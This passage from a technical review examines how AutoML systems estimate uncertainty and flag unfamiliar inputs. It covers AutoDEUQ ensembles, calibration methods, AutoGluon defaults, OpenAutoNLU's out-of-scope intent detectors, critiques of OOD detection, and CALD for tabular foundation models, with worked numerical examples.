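The main comparison used ten public datasets of 308 to 515,345 rows, on subjects such as concrete strength, building energy use and song release years. AutoDEUQ had the best likelihood on eight of them. Its mean rank for likelihood among six methods was 1.5, against 2.5 for ordinary deep ensembles and 3.4 for Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random parts of one network switched off. Its mean rank for prediction error was 1.3.

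Egele and colleagues copied the scores of four of the five rival methods from earlier papers, so the methods may not have been trained on the same data splits or with similar effort. They ran only the fifth themselves, the hyper ensemble, which they had to adapt to regression. It varies training settings but keeps one network design. Its loss on the protein dataset was 21.12, while no other method exceeded 3.12. They attribute the high loss to its simple network design. A comparison with a method that performs this badly provides little evidence about the value of varying the design as well as the settings.

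More accurate predictions alone can also improve the likelihood. If a model's errors and its predicted standard deviations both halve, the second term of the loss stays the same and the first falls by log 2, or 0.69. The table below applies this rule to the published scores, and its last column gives the expected fall in loss if the error bars had only shrunk in proportion to the errors. The table omits the naval propulsion dataset because its errors round to zero.

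| Dataset | Error, deep ensemble | Error, AutoDEUQ | Actual fall in loss | Fall expected from smaller errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 3.28 | 3.09 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| Concrete | 6.03 | 4.38 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Energy | 2.09 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 1.68 |
| Robot arm (kin8nm) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Power plant | 4.11 | 3.43 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Protein | 4.71 | 3.52 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Wine | 0.64 | 0.62 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
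| Yacht | 1.58 | 0.44 | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| Song year | 8.89 | 7.91 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

By this rough calculation, smaller errors would account for at least four fifths of the gain on every dataset where AutoDEUQ did better. The benchmarks therefore show that the search found more accurate networks, but they give little sign that its error bars matched the size of the errors better. A more direct test would compare AutoDEUQ's ensemble with one made by restarting the best network from the search five times. Egele and colleagues ran this kind of comparison only on the one-input problem, with a network they had tuned by hand.

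The benchmarks also used random splits, so the test rows resembled the training rows. Only the one-input problem tested unfamiliar inputs. Egele and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a lot of computation, and left classification for later work.

### When the members are too alike

AutoML systems increasingly include tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables, often synthetic ones, and predict on a new table without retraining. Building an ensemble of several such models takes little compute because it doesn't require training 500 networks. In *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models*, Tanna, Desai and colleagues (2026) combined six of them in six ways on 153 classification tasks and found that the models mostly fail on the same cases.

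They measured this with the Q-statistic. For two models, let $a$ be the number of cases both get right, $b$ the number both get wrong, and $c$ and $d$ the numbers that only the first or only the second gets right. Then

$$Q = \frac{ab - cd}{ab + cd}$$

Q is 0 if the models' errors are independent and 1 if at least one of the models is never right alone. The six models had an average Q of 0.961. Suppose two models classify 1,000 two-class cases. They are both right on 850 and both wrong on 80, and each is right alone on 35, so Q is 0.965. Each model makes 115 errors, and no weighted average of their probabilities can correct the 80 they share.

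Even with a Q this high, a perfect combination in the example would remove 35 of the 115 errors. The measured gains are stronger evidence that combining these models has limited benefit. The best ensemble, a two-level stack that feeds predictions into further models, was 0.18% more accurate than the strongest single model and took 253 times as much computation. Three of the six ensembles were significantly worse than that single model. Tanna and colleagues attribute the limited benefit to the models' similar pretraining on synthetic tables. They didn't test adding other kinds of model, such as boosted decision trees, which might make different errors.

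When a system measures doubt by how much its models disagree, errors the models share matter more than a missing 0.18%. Six models trained on similar synthetic tables may agree on a case that none of them handles well. Running each model with three random seeds didn't help either. At 95% accuracy, that ensemble could answer only 62.1% of cases, compared with 68.4% for the best single model. Part of this loss may come from the weaker models in the average rather than from the seeds.

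Tanna and colleagues also report that stacking, in which a second model learns how to combine the first models' predictions, can worsen calibration. With logistic regression as the second model, the ensemble had the second-best average rank of all 12 methods for accuracy, but came second to last for log-loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. The second model had learned to push probabilities towards 0 and 1. Calibration was consistently worse across tasks, but not by much. On a smaller set of tasks, the expected calibration error was 0.0272, against 0.0236 for the best single model. Tanna and colleagues recommend greedy selection, the method AutoDEUQ uses, as the default. It had an error of 0.0253 and matched the best single model's accuracy.

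### Correcting probabilities after training

Many systems repair overconfidence with a correction fitted after training. This is post-hoc calibration: the model stays fixed, and a small function learns from held-out cases how to convert its probabilities into better ones. Temperature scaling, the simplest version, has one constant, $T$:

$$p_k^{\text{new}} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. A $T$ below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme. For two classes, Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, instead of a smooth curve.

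*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of these methods in 1,791 experiments, each pairing a dataset with a trained model. It ranked the methods by how much they improved the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. A ranking by calibration error would favour methods that discard information, for example by giving every case the same probability, whereas the Brier score penalises that loss.

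Calibration helped most on image classifiers and least on classical models for tables, such as random forests and boosted trees. Berta and colleagues report a win rate, which is the average share of competing methods that a method beats and doesn't measure the size of the improvement. They count "no calibration" as one of the methods. On two-class tables with classical models, no calibration won about 50% of comparisons and the best methods won only about 60%. With newer models for tables, including foundation models, the best three methods won more than 70%. On images, one method won more than 80%, while no calibration won less than 20%.

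Smooth corrections worked better than those that sort predictions into bins, and some binning methods gave worse predictions than no calibration at all. The best methods for two classes were closely related to Platt scaling. For more than two classes, structured matrix scaling worked best. It adjusts each class's probability using those of all the others and penalises large adjustments to avoid overfitting.

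One constant can't repair an ensemble that overstates noise and understates its own ignorance. Raising the temperature makes the ensemble more cautious everywhere, and lowering it makes it more confident everywhere. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two constants. The first, $c_1$, is a temperature for each member, and the second, $c_2$, stretches or shrinks the members' disagreement. If $f_m$ holds the raw scores of member $m$ and $\bar f$ their average over the $M$ members, the corrected probabilities are

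$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{Softmax}\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\bar f + c_2 f_m}{c_1}\right)$$

Softmax turns scores into probabilities. Suppose an ensemble has two models and must choose between two classes. On a familiar input, both models give the first class log-odds of 1, so the ensemble gives it a probability of 73%. On an unfamiliar input, one model gives log-odds of 0 and the other gives 2, so the ensemble's probability is 69%. With $c_1 = 0.5$ and $c_2 = 3$, the probability rises to 88% on the familiar input and drops to 51% on the unfamiliar one, whereas a single temperature would have moved both in the same direction.

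JUCAL chooses the constants that give the lowest log-loss on validation data. In tests on text classification, it cut log-loss by up to 15% compared with other calibration methods. With JUCAL, a greedy ensemble of five models often beat a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50. JUCAL uses the members' separate predictions, so it can change which cases rank as most doubtful, while temperature scaling cannot do this with two classes. Heiss and colleagues tested it on text and images but not on tables. The second constant can only magnify existing disagreement, so it would do little for foundation models that all make the same mistake.

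### Calibration on unfamiliar data

Post-hoc calibration methods learn their correction from familiar data, so the correction can be wrong for unfamiliar data. Suppose a model's error bars are 2 units wide on familiar data, where its typical error is 1, and 4 units wide on unfamiliar data, where its typical error is 10. Calibrating on the familiar data halves all the error bars. This makes them right for the familiar data but shrinks them from 4 to 2 for the unfamiliar data, where they should have grown to 10.

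In *When Active Learning Fails*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with neural networks that predict the properties of materials. They removed every compound containing fluorine from the training data and treated those compounds as unfamiliar, then repeated the experiment with iron. Fluorine was a much more severe test than iron: for formation energy, a measure of a compound's stability, the average error was about 0.04 electronvolts per atom on familiar compounds, 0.06 on iron compounds and 1.09 on fluorine compounds.

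Dale and colleagues measured uncertainty by the spread in predictions from five networks trained from different random seeds, and also from networks sampled around a single trained one. They calibrated the spread on familiar compounds with either a scaling factor or a small neural network. In the fluorine test for formation energy, the small neural network removed almost all miscalibration on familiar compounds, but the cruder scaling factor gave slightly better calibration on compounds with fluorine.

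Across the tasks, success on familiar data was a poor guide to how calibration would perform on unfamiliar data. In some cases calibration improved the uncertainty estimates on familiar data and worsened them on unfamiliar data, and in others the reverse happened. In one task, the scaling factor failed on familiar compounds because their errors were far from normally distributed, yet it improved the error bars on unfamiliar ones.

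They then tested whether the uncertainty reflected missing knowledge. If it did, adding the most uncertain compounds to the training data should help more than adding random ones. In the formation-energy test with fluorine, random choice did as well or better until the training data included about a fifth of the available fluorine compounds. With iron, all the methods did about equally well. Calibration seldom helped, and calibrating with a scaling factor could not help, because multiplying every uncertainty by the same number leaves their order unchanged. Random forests and boosted trees gave similar results.

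These experiments cover two elements and a small solubility dataset, and many of the differences fall within the variation between repeated runs. Uncertainty was still higher on fluorine compounds than on familiar ones, so ensembles may still be useful on unfamiliar data. But the spread was too small for the size of the errors, and using it to choose which fluorine compounds to learn from next worked little better than choosing at random. AutoDEUQ's more varied ensembles might do better, but Egele and colleagues didn't run a test of this kind on real data.

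### What AutoGluon does by default

AutoGluon, one of the most widely used open AutoML systems, uses the same selection method as AutoDEUQ but does not split the variance as AutoDEUQ does. According to AutoGluon's documentation from November 2026, the system combines its models into a weighted average by greedy ensemble selection, unless the user chooses another method. Users can ask for each model's predictions and calculate the spread themselves.

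Calibration is set to "auto", which often leaves it off. AutoGluon's source code from May 2026 calibrates a classifier only if the user's chosen metric needs probabilities, so someone who optimises for accuracy gets uncalibrated probabilities unless they request calibration. The code also requires at least 3,000 validation rows for two classes, 500 for more classes and 1,000 for quantile regression, which predicts limits such as the 5th and 95th percentiles. These minimums are meant to prevent overfitting, but they have had little testing. Comments in the code name a single test dataset for each of the first two and describe the third as "just a guess".

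The 3,000-row minimum excludes many tables. Under the default preset, AutoGluon holds out 20% of a table with 2,500 rows and 1% of one with 250,000 rows. This gives 500 and 2,500 validation rows, both too few for automatic calibration with two classes. The higher-quality presets usually use cross-validation, which produces a validation prediction for every row, so tables with far fewer rows can qualify.

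When AutoGluon calibrates a classifier, it uses temperature scaling by default. The November documentation also lists a "logistic" option, which uses Platt scaling for two classes and structured matrix scaling for more, in line with CalArena's results. AutoGluon keeps the correction only if it improves the cross-validation score. For quantile regression, it shifts the predicted limits so they contain the right share of validation cases. It does not calibrate ordinary regression, so a user who wants an interval has to request quantiles.

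All of these corrections use validation rows that normally come from the same source as the training data. AutoGluon's *Version 1.6.0* release notes (2026) describe one improvement for data that change over time, which lets users train on earlier rows and validate on later ones in every internal split. The notes mention no detector for unfamiliar inputs, so a new kind of loan application would still get a prediction in the usual form.

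## How OpenAutoNLU flags texts outside its categories

OpenAutoNLU, an open-source Python library from MWS AI, builds models that sort short texts into categories. Unlike AutoGluon, it has a detector that can flag a text that fits none of the categories. The library's main use is intent classification, which means working out what a user wants. For example, a bank's chatbot might sort messages into lost cards, exchange rates and failed transfers. An ordinary classifier would assign a question about mortgages to one of these categories, even though it fits none of them.

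Failing to flag an out-of-scope message is usually worse than flagging an in-scope one by mistake. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019) explains that missing an out-of-scope message leads to a completely wrong response, while a false alarm only prompts the user to try again. In the paper's tests, BERT, a widely used language model, classified 96.9% of in-scope messages correctly but recognised only 40.3% of out-of-scope ones, even though its training data included out-of-scope examples.

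### Which AutoML tools have a detector

In *OpenAutoNLU*, Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues (2026) compared their library with four other AutoML tools that can classify text. AutoGluon, H2O and LightAutoML had no out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. AutoIntent, a library for intent classification, had one method, which needed OOD examples for training. OpenAutoNLU offers a choice of methods and can work without such examples.

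Later releases of AutoGluon and H2O have not added this kind of detection. H2O's current documentation, *H2O AutoML*, lists only ordinary predictive models, such as boosted trees and neural networks, among the algorithms that its search trains. *New features in H2O 3.22* (LeDell and Kurka, 2018) announced a suitable tool, an anomaly detector called Isolation Forest, but it belongs to the wider algorithm library and the AutoML search does not train it. *Changes coming to H2O-3 open source* describes changes to usage tracking and deployment in the next version. The only evidence on LightAutoML is the comparison by Arshinov and colleagues. AutoIntent's release highlights up to June 2026, reproduced in GitPedia's *deeppavlov/AutoIntent* (2026), mention no change to its detection.

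AutoML tools can include an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. CaTabRa, an automated tool for tables, trains one alongside a tuned classifier with a single function call. The simplest option in its *Out-of-Distribution* documentation divides each column into equal bins and flags any value that lands in a bin with no training data. If a bank's training data covered only borrowers under 80, this detector would flag an applicant aged 95.

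### Three ways to score a text

OpenAutoNLU's detectors score one message at a time, unlike tests that compare a whole batch of new data with the training data. The simplest uses the classifier's confidence. The classifier gives each category $k$ a raw score $z_k$ and converts the scores to probabilities, and the detector takes the highest:

$$s(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

It flags the message if $s(x)$ is below a threshold. Here are three invented messages to the bank's chatbot:

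| Message | Lost card | Exchange rate | Failed transfer | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I've lost my card" | 5 | 1 | 0 | 98% |
| "Do you offer mortgages?" | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 40% |
| "I've lost my house keys" | 4 | 1 | 0 | 94% |

With a threshold of 70%, the detector flags the mortgage question but misses the message about lost house keys. The classifier relies on the word "lost" because it separates lost cards from the other two categories, so the chatbot offers to block a card.

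The second detector uses the model's embedding of the message, a list of numbers $e(x)$ that represents its content. In its usual form, it measures the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest training category:

$$D^2(x) = \min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average embedding of category $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how far embeddings spread in each direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A message 3 units from the average on the first feature has a Mahalanobis distance of 3/2 = 1.5. A message only 2 units away on the second has a distance of 2/0.5 = 4, so it is more unusual.

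OpenAutoNLU uses a variant called marginal Mahalanobis distance. MWS AI's documentation, *OpenAutoNLU Pipeline*, describes it as distance from the embedding distribution, which suggests a single average for all training messages. If so, the method could miss unfamiliar messages that fall between categories. For example, suppose two equally common categories are centred at −5 and 5 on one feature, each with a standard deviation of 1. A message at 0 would be 5 standard deviations from both centres, but its marginal distance would be zero because it lies exactly at the overall average. Real embeddings have hundreds of features, which gives such a message more chances to differ from the average.

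The third option adds an "out of scope" category during training and flags a message when this category gets the highest score. It needs no threshold, but it must be trained on examples of messages that fit none of the other categories.

AutoIntent also relies on a threshold. One part of the system produces probabilities and another turns them into a decision, so the tool can try many thresholds without recalculating the probabilities. *AutoIntent* (Alekseev, Solomatin and colleagues, 2025) compares the tool with AutoGluon and H2O on CLINC150, a dataset with 150 intents and a set of out-of-scope messages. AutoGluon and H2O had no out-of-scope detector, so the researchers gave them an extra category for those messages. F1 for out-of-scope messages was 0.768 for AutoIntent, 0.485 for AutoGluon and 0.407 for H2O. Alekseev and colleagues attribute AutoIntent's higher score to its tuned threshold.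 The tools also used different models, but AutoGluon's accuracy on in-scope messages was almost the same as AutoIntent's (95.8% against 96.1%), so better classification alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Choosing a method and setting the threshold

OpenAutoNLU chooses a training method by counting the examples in the smallest category, and each method has a default detector:

| Examples in smallest category | Training method | Default detector |
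|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | AncSetFit | Highest probability |
| 6–80 | SetFit | Highest probability |
| More than 80 | Full fine-tuning | Marginal Mahalanobis distance |

SetFit trains a language model on pairs of texts so that texts from the same category get similar embeddings, then fits a simple classifier to the embeddings. AncSetFit also uses a written description of each category. Full fine-tuning adjusts the whole language model. Arshinov and colleagues chose the limits of 5 and 80 by comparing how well the three methods classified texts from known categories, not how well their detectors worked. A table that grows from 80 to 81 examples per category therefore gets a different detector, whether or not the new one works better.

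Synthetic data can also trigger the switch to full fine-tuning. If more than 30% of the categories have 80 examples or fewer, the library adds synthetic examples to bring the small ones up to 81, either by altering characters and words or by asking a language model for paraphrases. It then recounts the examples and usually switches. A category with 20 real messages may therefore consist mostly of near copies. These could make the normal spread of embeddings look smaller than it is, which would raise the distances of genuine but unusually worded messages. Arshinov and colleagues did not report a test of this.

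The highest-probability and Mahalanobis detectors both need a threshold, which is hard to set without real examples of unfamiliar texts. OpenAutoNLU generates gibberish sentences, whose words are random sequences of letters, and uses them as the unfamiliar texts when it tunes the threshold on validation data. The user can then multiply the threshold by a factor to make detection stricter or more lenient.

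Gibberish is so unlike real messages that it is little help in choosing the threshold. Suppose all genuine validation messages have a distance below 6 and all gibberish a distance above 20. Any threshold between 6 and 20 separates the two perfectly. If mortgage questions have a distance of 9, a threshold of 7 flags them and a threshold of 13 does not, but both thresholds perform equally well on the validation data. The multiplying factor does not help unless the user has real OOD messages to test it on.

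Other systems use harder substitutes. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues, 2024) trains its classifier on synthetic outliers and real phrases from general-purpose datasets. One of CaTabRa's detectors moves a real row step by step until it is a set distance from every training row, then trains a classifier to tell such rows from the originals. These artificial rows start close to the real data, so they should give a better idea of where its border lies. OpenAutoNLU already uses language models to write extra training and test messages for known categories. The same models could presumably write plausible banking questions that the chatbot doesn't cover.

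### Results on four intent datasets

Arshinov and colleagues tested the library on Banking77, HWU64, MASSIVE and SNIPS, four public collections of user requests. In each, they trained on a random 80% of the categories and held out the rest. The OOD test texts came in equal parts from the held-out categories, another of the datasets and the gibberish generator. They ran each test with three random seeds.

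The table pairs F1 for detecting OOD texts with in-domain F1, the average F1 over the known categories. In the first pair of columns, the library had no OOD training examples. In the second, it had OOD examples from the same three sources, half as many as its ordinary training texts.

| Dataset | In-domain F1, no examples | OOD F1, no examples | In-domain F1, with examples | OOD F1, with examples |
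|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 0.912 | 0.433 | 0.905 | 0.362 |
| HWU64 | 0.890 | 0.378 | 0.893 | 0.276 |
| MASSIVE | 0.876 | 0.515 | 0.875 | 0.471 |
| SNIPS | 0.921 | 0.761 | 0.928 | 0.782 |

Classification of known categories was good on all four datasets. OOD detection was much weaker on all but SNIPS, and training with OOD examples made it worse on the other three. Arshinov and colleagues take this as a sign that the detector already works well without examples, but the drop is odd because the examples came from the same sources as the test texts. One possible reason is that OOD texts made up a third of the training data but a much smaller share of the test data. A classifier trained on that mix may wrongly flag too many known-category texts as OOD. When the test data contain few OOD texts, even a few such errors per category can lower OOD F1 a lot while barely affecting in-domain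 F1.

AutoIntent did worse. In its better setting, which was trained with OOD examples, its OOD F1 was 0.179 on Banking77, 0.196 on HWU64, 0.366 on MASSIVE and 0.707 on SNIPS. All four scores are below the 0.768 that its developers measured on CLINC150. Each team was testing its own tool, and the two used different mixes of texts, so neither result is enough to judge how good AutoIntent's detector is.

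Tools without a detector lose accuracy too, because they assign every OOD text to a known category. On SNIPS, AutoGluon's in-domain F1 was 0.915 when the test contained no OOD texts and 0.763 when it did. OpenAutoNLU's fell only from 0.953 to 0.921. On Banking77, however, AutoGluon lost only 0.015 and still scored higher than OpenAutoNLU, 0.920 to 0.912. It also led on HWU64, although Arshinov and colleagues write that their library was best or tied for best there.

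### How easy cases can hide missed ones

SNIPS probably looks better than the other datasets partly because it has only seven categories. Arshinov and colleagues set the number of OOD texts to roughly the size of one large category, so these texts are a bigger share of the test when there are few categories. Suppose each category has 100 test texts, there are 100 OOD texts, and a detector catches 80 of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. With five known categories, it raises 25 false alarms and its F1 is 0.78. With 50, it raises 250 false alarms and its F1 is 0.37, even though its detection and false-alarm rates are the same. OOD F1 scores therefore aren't comparable across the four datasets, and they don't predict performance in a chatbot where out-of-scope messages are rarer or more common.

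The mix of OOD texts matters just as much. Researchers call inputs that resemble the training data near-OOD and very different ones far-OOD. Arshinov and colleagues define four levels of distance, but the nearest one, held-out categories on the same general subject as the training categories, is missing from their description of the test set. They report one F1 for the remaining three together. The example below compares two invented detectors that each raise 100 false alarms:

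| Source of OOD texts | Number | Caught by detector A | Caught by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Another dataset | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Held-out categories | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| All | 300 | 210 | 210 |

Detectors A and B both have an F1 of 0.69, but on the held-out categories alone, A's F1 is 0.18 and B's is 0.46. B would be far more useful to a bank, because customers seldom type random letters but often ask about banking services that the chatbot doesn't cover. A also had an unfair advantage in the test if its developers set its threshold on gibberish, as OpenAutoNLU does.

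A detector that catches all the gibberish but none of the other unfamiliar texts, and raises no false alarms, has a precision of 1 and a recall of one third, so its F1 is 0.50. OpenAutoNLU's published scores on Banking77 and HWU64, 0.433 and 0.378, are below that. A detector that also catches every text from the other dataset has an F1 of 0.80, which is above the library's scores on MASSIVE and SNIPS. OpenAutoNLU may well have caught many messages from held-out categories, but it could have earned all four scores without catching any. Separate recall figures for the three sources, along with the false-alarm rate, would show how many it caught.

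### Choosing a detector without examples of novelty

An AutoML system chooses between models by validation score, but it can't choose between OOD detectors this way without labelled OOD inputs. Gibberish may be a poor substitute, because the detector that works best on it may not work best on real messages. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *MetaOOD* to choose detectors by their past results. Their system chooses among 11 detectors for image classifiers, including detectors based on highest probability and Mahalanobis distance.

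Qin and colleagues first ran every detector on a set of older tasks for which they knew which images were OOD, and recorded the AUROC of each. A language model converted short written descriptions of the datasets and the detectors into embeddings. They then trained a model of boosted trees, $f$, to predict the performance $P_{ij}$ of detector $j$ on task $i$ from the two embeddings. For a new task, the system picks the detector with the highest predicted performance:

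$$j^* = \arg\max_j f\left(E^{\text{data}}_{\text{new}},\, E^{\text{detector}}_j\right)$$

MetaOOD chooses a detector in seconds because it doesn't have to run any of them. On 24 test tasks, it had a better average rank than 11 alternatives, including choosing at random and combining all the detectors. The differences were statistically significant, with p-values from below 0.0001 to 0.036. Always using Openmax, the detector with the best average record, was one of the stronger alternatives. GPT-4o mini, which received only the written descriptions, chose Openmax every time.

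The 24 tasks are pairs drawn from a small number of image collections, so they are not independent and the p-values are probably too low. A better rank can also mean only a tiny gain in AUROC. A more basic problem is that MetaOOD's description of a task covers the test data, including the collection that supplies the unfamiliar images. If a bank could describe its future out-of-scope messages, it could write examples of them. MetaOOD also makes a recommendation even when no past task resembles the new one, and Qin and colleagues want a later version to be able to output "I do not know".

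OpenAutoNLU picks the detector based on the training method, and users who want a different detector must choose it themselves. Arshinov and colleagues plan to add a model that would choose the training method, data augmentation and detector together, based on features of the dataset. To train it, they would need past tasks with realistic out-of-distribution texts.

### Do detectors answer the right question?

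Choosing better among detectors helps only if at least one of them can recognise the novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual detectors are unsuited to the task. Confidence scores measure whether the model is unsure which known label to give, and distance scores measure whether its features look unusual. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

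Bayes' rule makes the difference precise. The odds that an input $x$ is OOD are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{familiar})} \times \frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x\mid \text{familiar})}$$

From training data, a detector can learn at most $p(x\mid\text{familiar})$, how likely an input is among familiar ones. The probability that the input is unfamiliar also depends on $p(x\mid\text{OOD})$, how likely it is among unfamiliar ones, and on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Without some assumption about these, the detector can't distinguish a rare message that belongs to a known category from a new kind of message.

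Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The classifier had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. To estimate how much of this kind of error is unavoidable for any detector, they trained a separate linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. On a hard test with images from new categories, this classifier's error (1 − AUROC) was above 0.05 even with features from the largest model they tried, which had been trained on internet-scale data.

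Mahalanobis distance did much worse than that classifier because it counts every feature, including those that don't help distinguish familiar data from OOD data. Keeping only the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But finding those directions required OOD images, and directions chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. In one experiment, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into ordinary Euclidean distance. Detection improved even though the fit to the familiar data got worse.

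Confidence scores failed in a different way. A model is rightly unsure about familiar photographs that show several objects and could take more than one label. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with OOD images, AUROC was about 0.6. They also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs, confidence scores also accepted more than 95% of pairs from the SNLI dataset and more than 92% from another dataset. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have had good reason to be confident, and flagging those pairs might only have been a nuisance.

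The criticism extends to ensembles, the method behind AutoDEUQ. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, but new categories keep appearing. In a small image experiment, Li and colleagues found that more training data made epistemic uncertainty worse at detecting OOD inputs. Adding an "anything else" category worked only for inputs that resembled that category's training examples. A classifier for keyboards and porcupines, given cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice.

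Bad tests may explain part of the poor record. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined a near-OOD benchmark whose supposedly unfamiliar set included a category from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this as a complement to the criticism rather than a rebuttal, because it found a gap between ordinary detectors and one with access to OOD data. It also confirms that moving the covariance towards the identity matrix helps.

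*General OOD Detection via Model-aware and Subspace-aware Variable Priority* (Lu and Ishwaran, 2025) addresses the problem of irrelevant features. Its detector compares each input with similar training cases and gives most weight to the variables that drive the model's prediction. This should reduce alarms over differences that don't affect the prediction. It helps less with the dog example, because dogs resemble cats on the features that distinguish cats from trucks.

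Li and colleagues accept that detection may suit some settings. They recommend first deciding whether the system should flag a change or cope with it. A banking chatbot, for example, should cope with typing errors and slang but flag requests for services outside its categories. For new categories, they consider adding a class the most natural remedy, provided its examples represent what the system will encounter. Collecting such examples is often unrealistic for a self-driving car, which can encounter something different each time. It is easier for a chatbot, because customers tend to ask for the same missing services repeatedly. The bank could have staff label a few hundred messages that the chatbot handled badly, then use some to train the extra category or set the threshold and keep the rest for testing.

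## How CALD warns that a pretrained table model is failing

CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement) checks a batch of new records and raises a single alarm for the whole batch, whereas OpenAutoNLU checks messages one at a time. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues designed CALD for tabular foundation models (*When to Trust a PFN*, 2026). These models can replace much of an AutoML system's search because one pretrained network predicts on any table. CALD is meant to warn of a harmful shift before anyone knows the true outcomes of the new records.

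### Predicting on a new table in one pass

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on TabPFN and TabICL, which are both prior-fitted networks (PFNs). A PFN takes the whole table as input and keeps its weights fixed, whereas an ordinary classifier adjusts its weights to each new table. The bank supplies its past loans with their outcomes (the support set) and the new applications. In one pass, the network then computes the probability of each outcome for each application.

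Inside the network, a mechanism called attention compares each application with the past loans. It builds a numerical description of the application from those loans, giving similar ones more weight. The final layers, called the decoder, turn this description into probabilities. Recent versions of TabPFN alternate between comparing rows and comparing columns. TabICL compresses each row before comparing rows, which takes less memory.

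Developers pretrain these networks on millions of synthetic tables. Each table comes from a randomly drawn process, such as a network of causes and effects. The developers hide the outcomes of some rows and adjust the network's weights until it predicts them well from the other rows. The best possible prediction is the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

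Here $D$ is the support set, $x$ is a new row, $y$ is its outcome and $\theta$ is one process that could have produced the table. The formula averages the predictions of all possible processes, weighting each by its probability given the table. Suppose two processes could have produced the bank's loan table. The first has a probability of 75% and gives an applicant a 10% chance of default. The second has a probability of 25% and gives the same applicant a 50% chance. The combined chance of default is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%. A PFN approximates this average without calculating the integral.

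In every synthetic table, the rows with hidden outcomes come from the same process as the rest. Pretraining therefore doesn't prepare the network for new rows that differ from the support set. If an application resembles none of the past loans, attention gives all the loans similar weights, and the description of the application approaches an average over the whole table. The model then makes nearly the same prediction for every such application.

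The mathematical argument for this collapse covers only networks with a single attention layer. TabPFN and TabICL have many, so Nguyen and colleagues measured the collapse directly. On Covertype, a forest dataset in which the new records come from much higher ground, TabPFN's descriptions of the new records were less than half as spread out as its descriptions of familiar ones. On bird photographs with a milder shift, the spread shrank by only about a fifth.

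### Uncertainty and accuracy in other tests

Averaging over many processes should give sensible uncertainty estimates if the real table resembles the synthetic ones. In *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) compared TabPFN v2.5 with Gaussian processes, the kind of model the Automatic Statistician builds. Most of their tasks were regression problems generated from known formulas. They scored each 95% interval by adding its width to 40 times the distance by which the true value fell outside it, then dividing by the outcome's standard deviation. Lower scores are better. An interval 4 units wide that misses the true value by 0.5 units scores 4 + 20 = 24 before the division.

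Which method was better depended on the number of training rows per column and the shape of the function. On the Ackley function, a standard test problem, the Gaussian process had better intervals with 10 rows per column, and TabPFN had better ones with 40. With 1,600 rows and 40 columns of low-noise data from the Griewank function, the Gaussian process scored 0.05 and TabPFN 0.97. With 400 rows and 10 columns from the Rosenbrock function, the Gaussian process scored 1.59 and TabPFN 0.50.

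Accurate predictions did not guarantee good intervals. On a low-noise buckling problem with only 40 rows, the Gaussian process made smaller errors than TabPFN, but its intervals were far too narrow and it scored 1.57. TabPFN's much wider intervals contained almost every true value and scored 0.66. Johnson and colleagues did not test shifted data, so their results provide little evidence about TabPFN's intervals on unfamiliar rows.

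Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, did test shifted data, but measured AUROC instead of intervals. They ran nine models on three datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of tables with built-in shifts. The share of borrowers who repaid changed in a lending dataset, and household poverty changed in a dataset on lead in children's blood. In a voting dataset, the models learned from other US regions and predicted turnout in the South.

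AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, depending on the type of shift. The drops were largest on the blood-lead data and smallest on the voting data. Models that did better on familiar data usually did better on shifted data too, so no model was especially robust.

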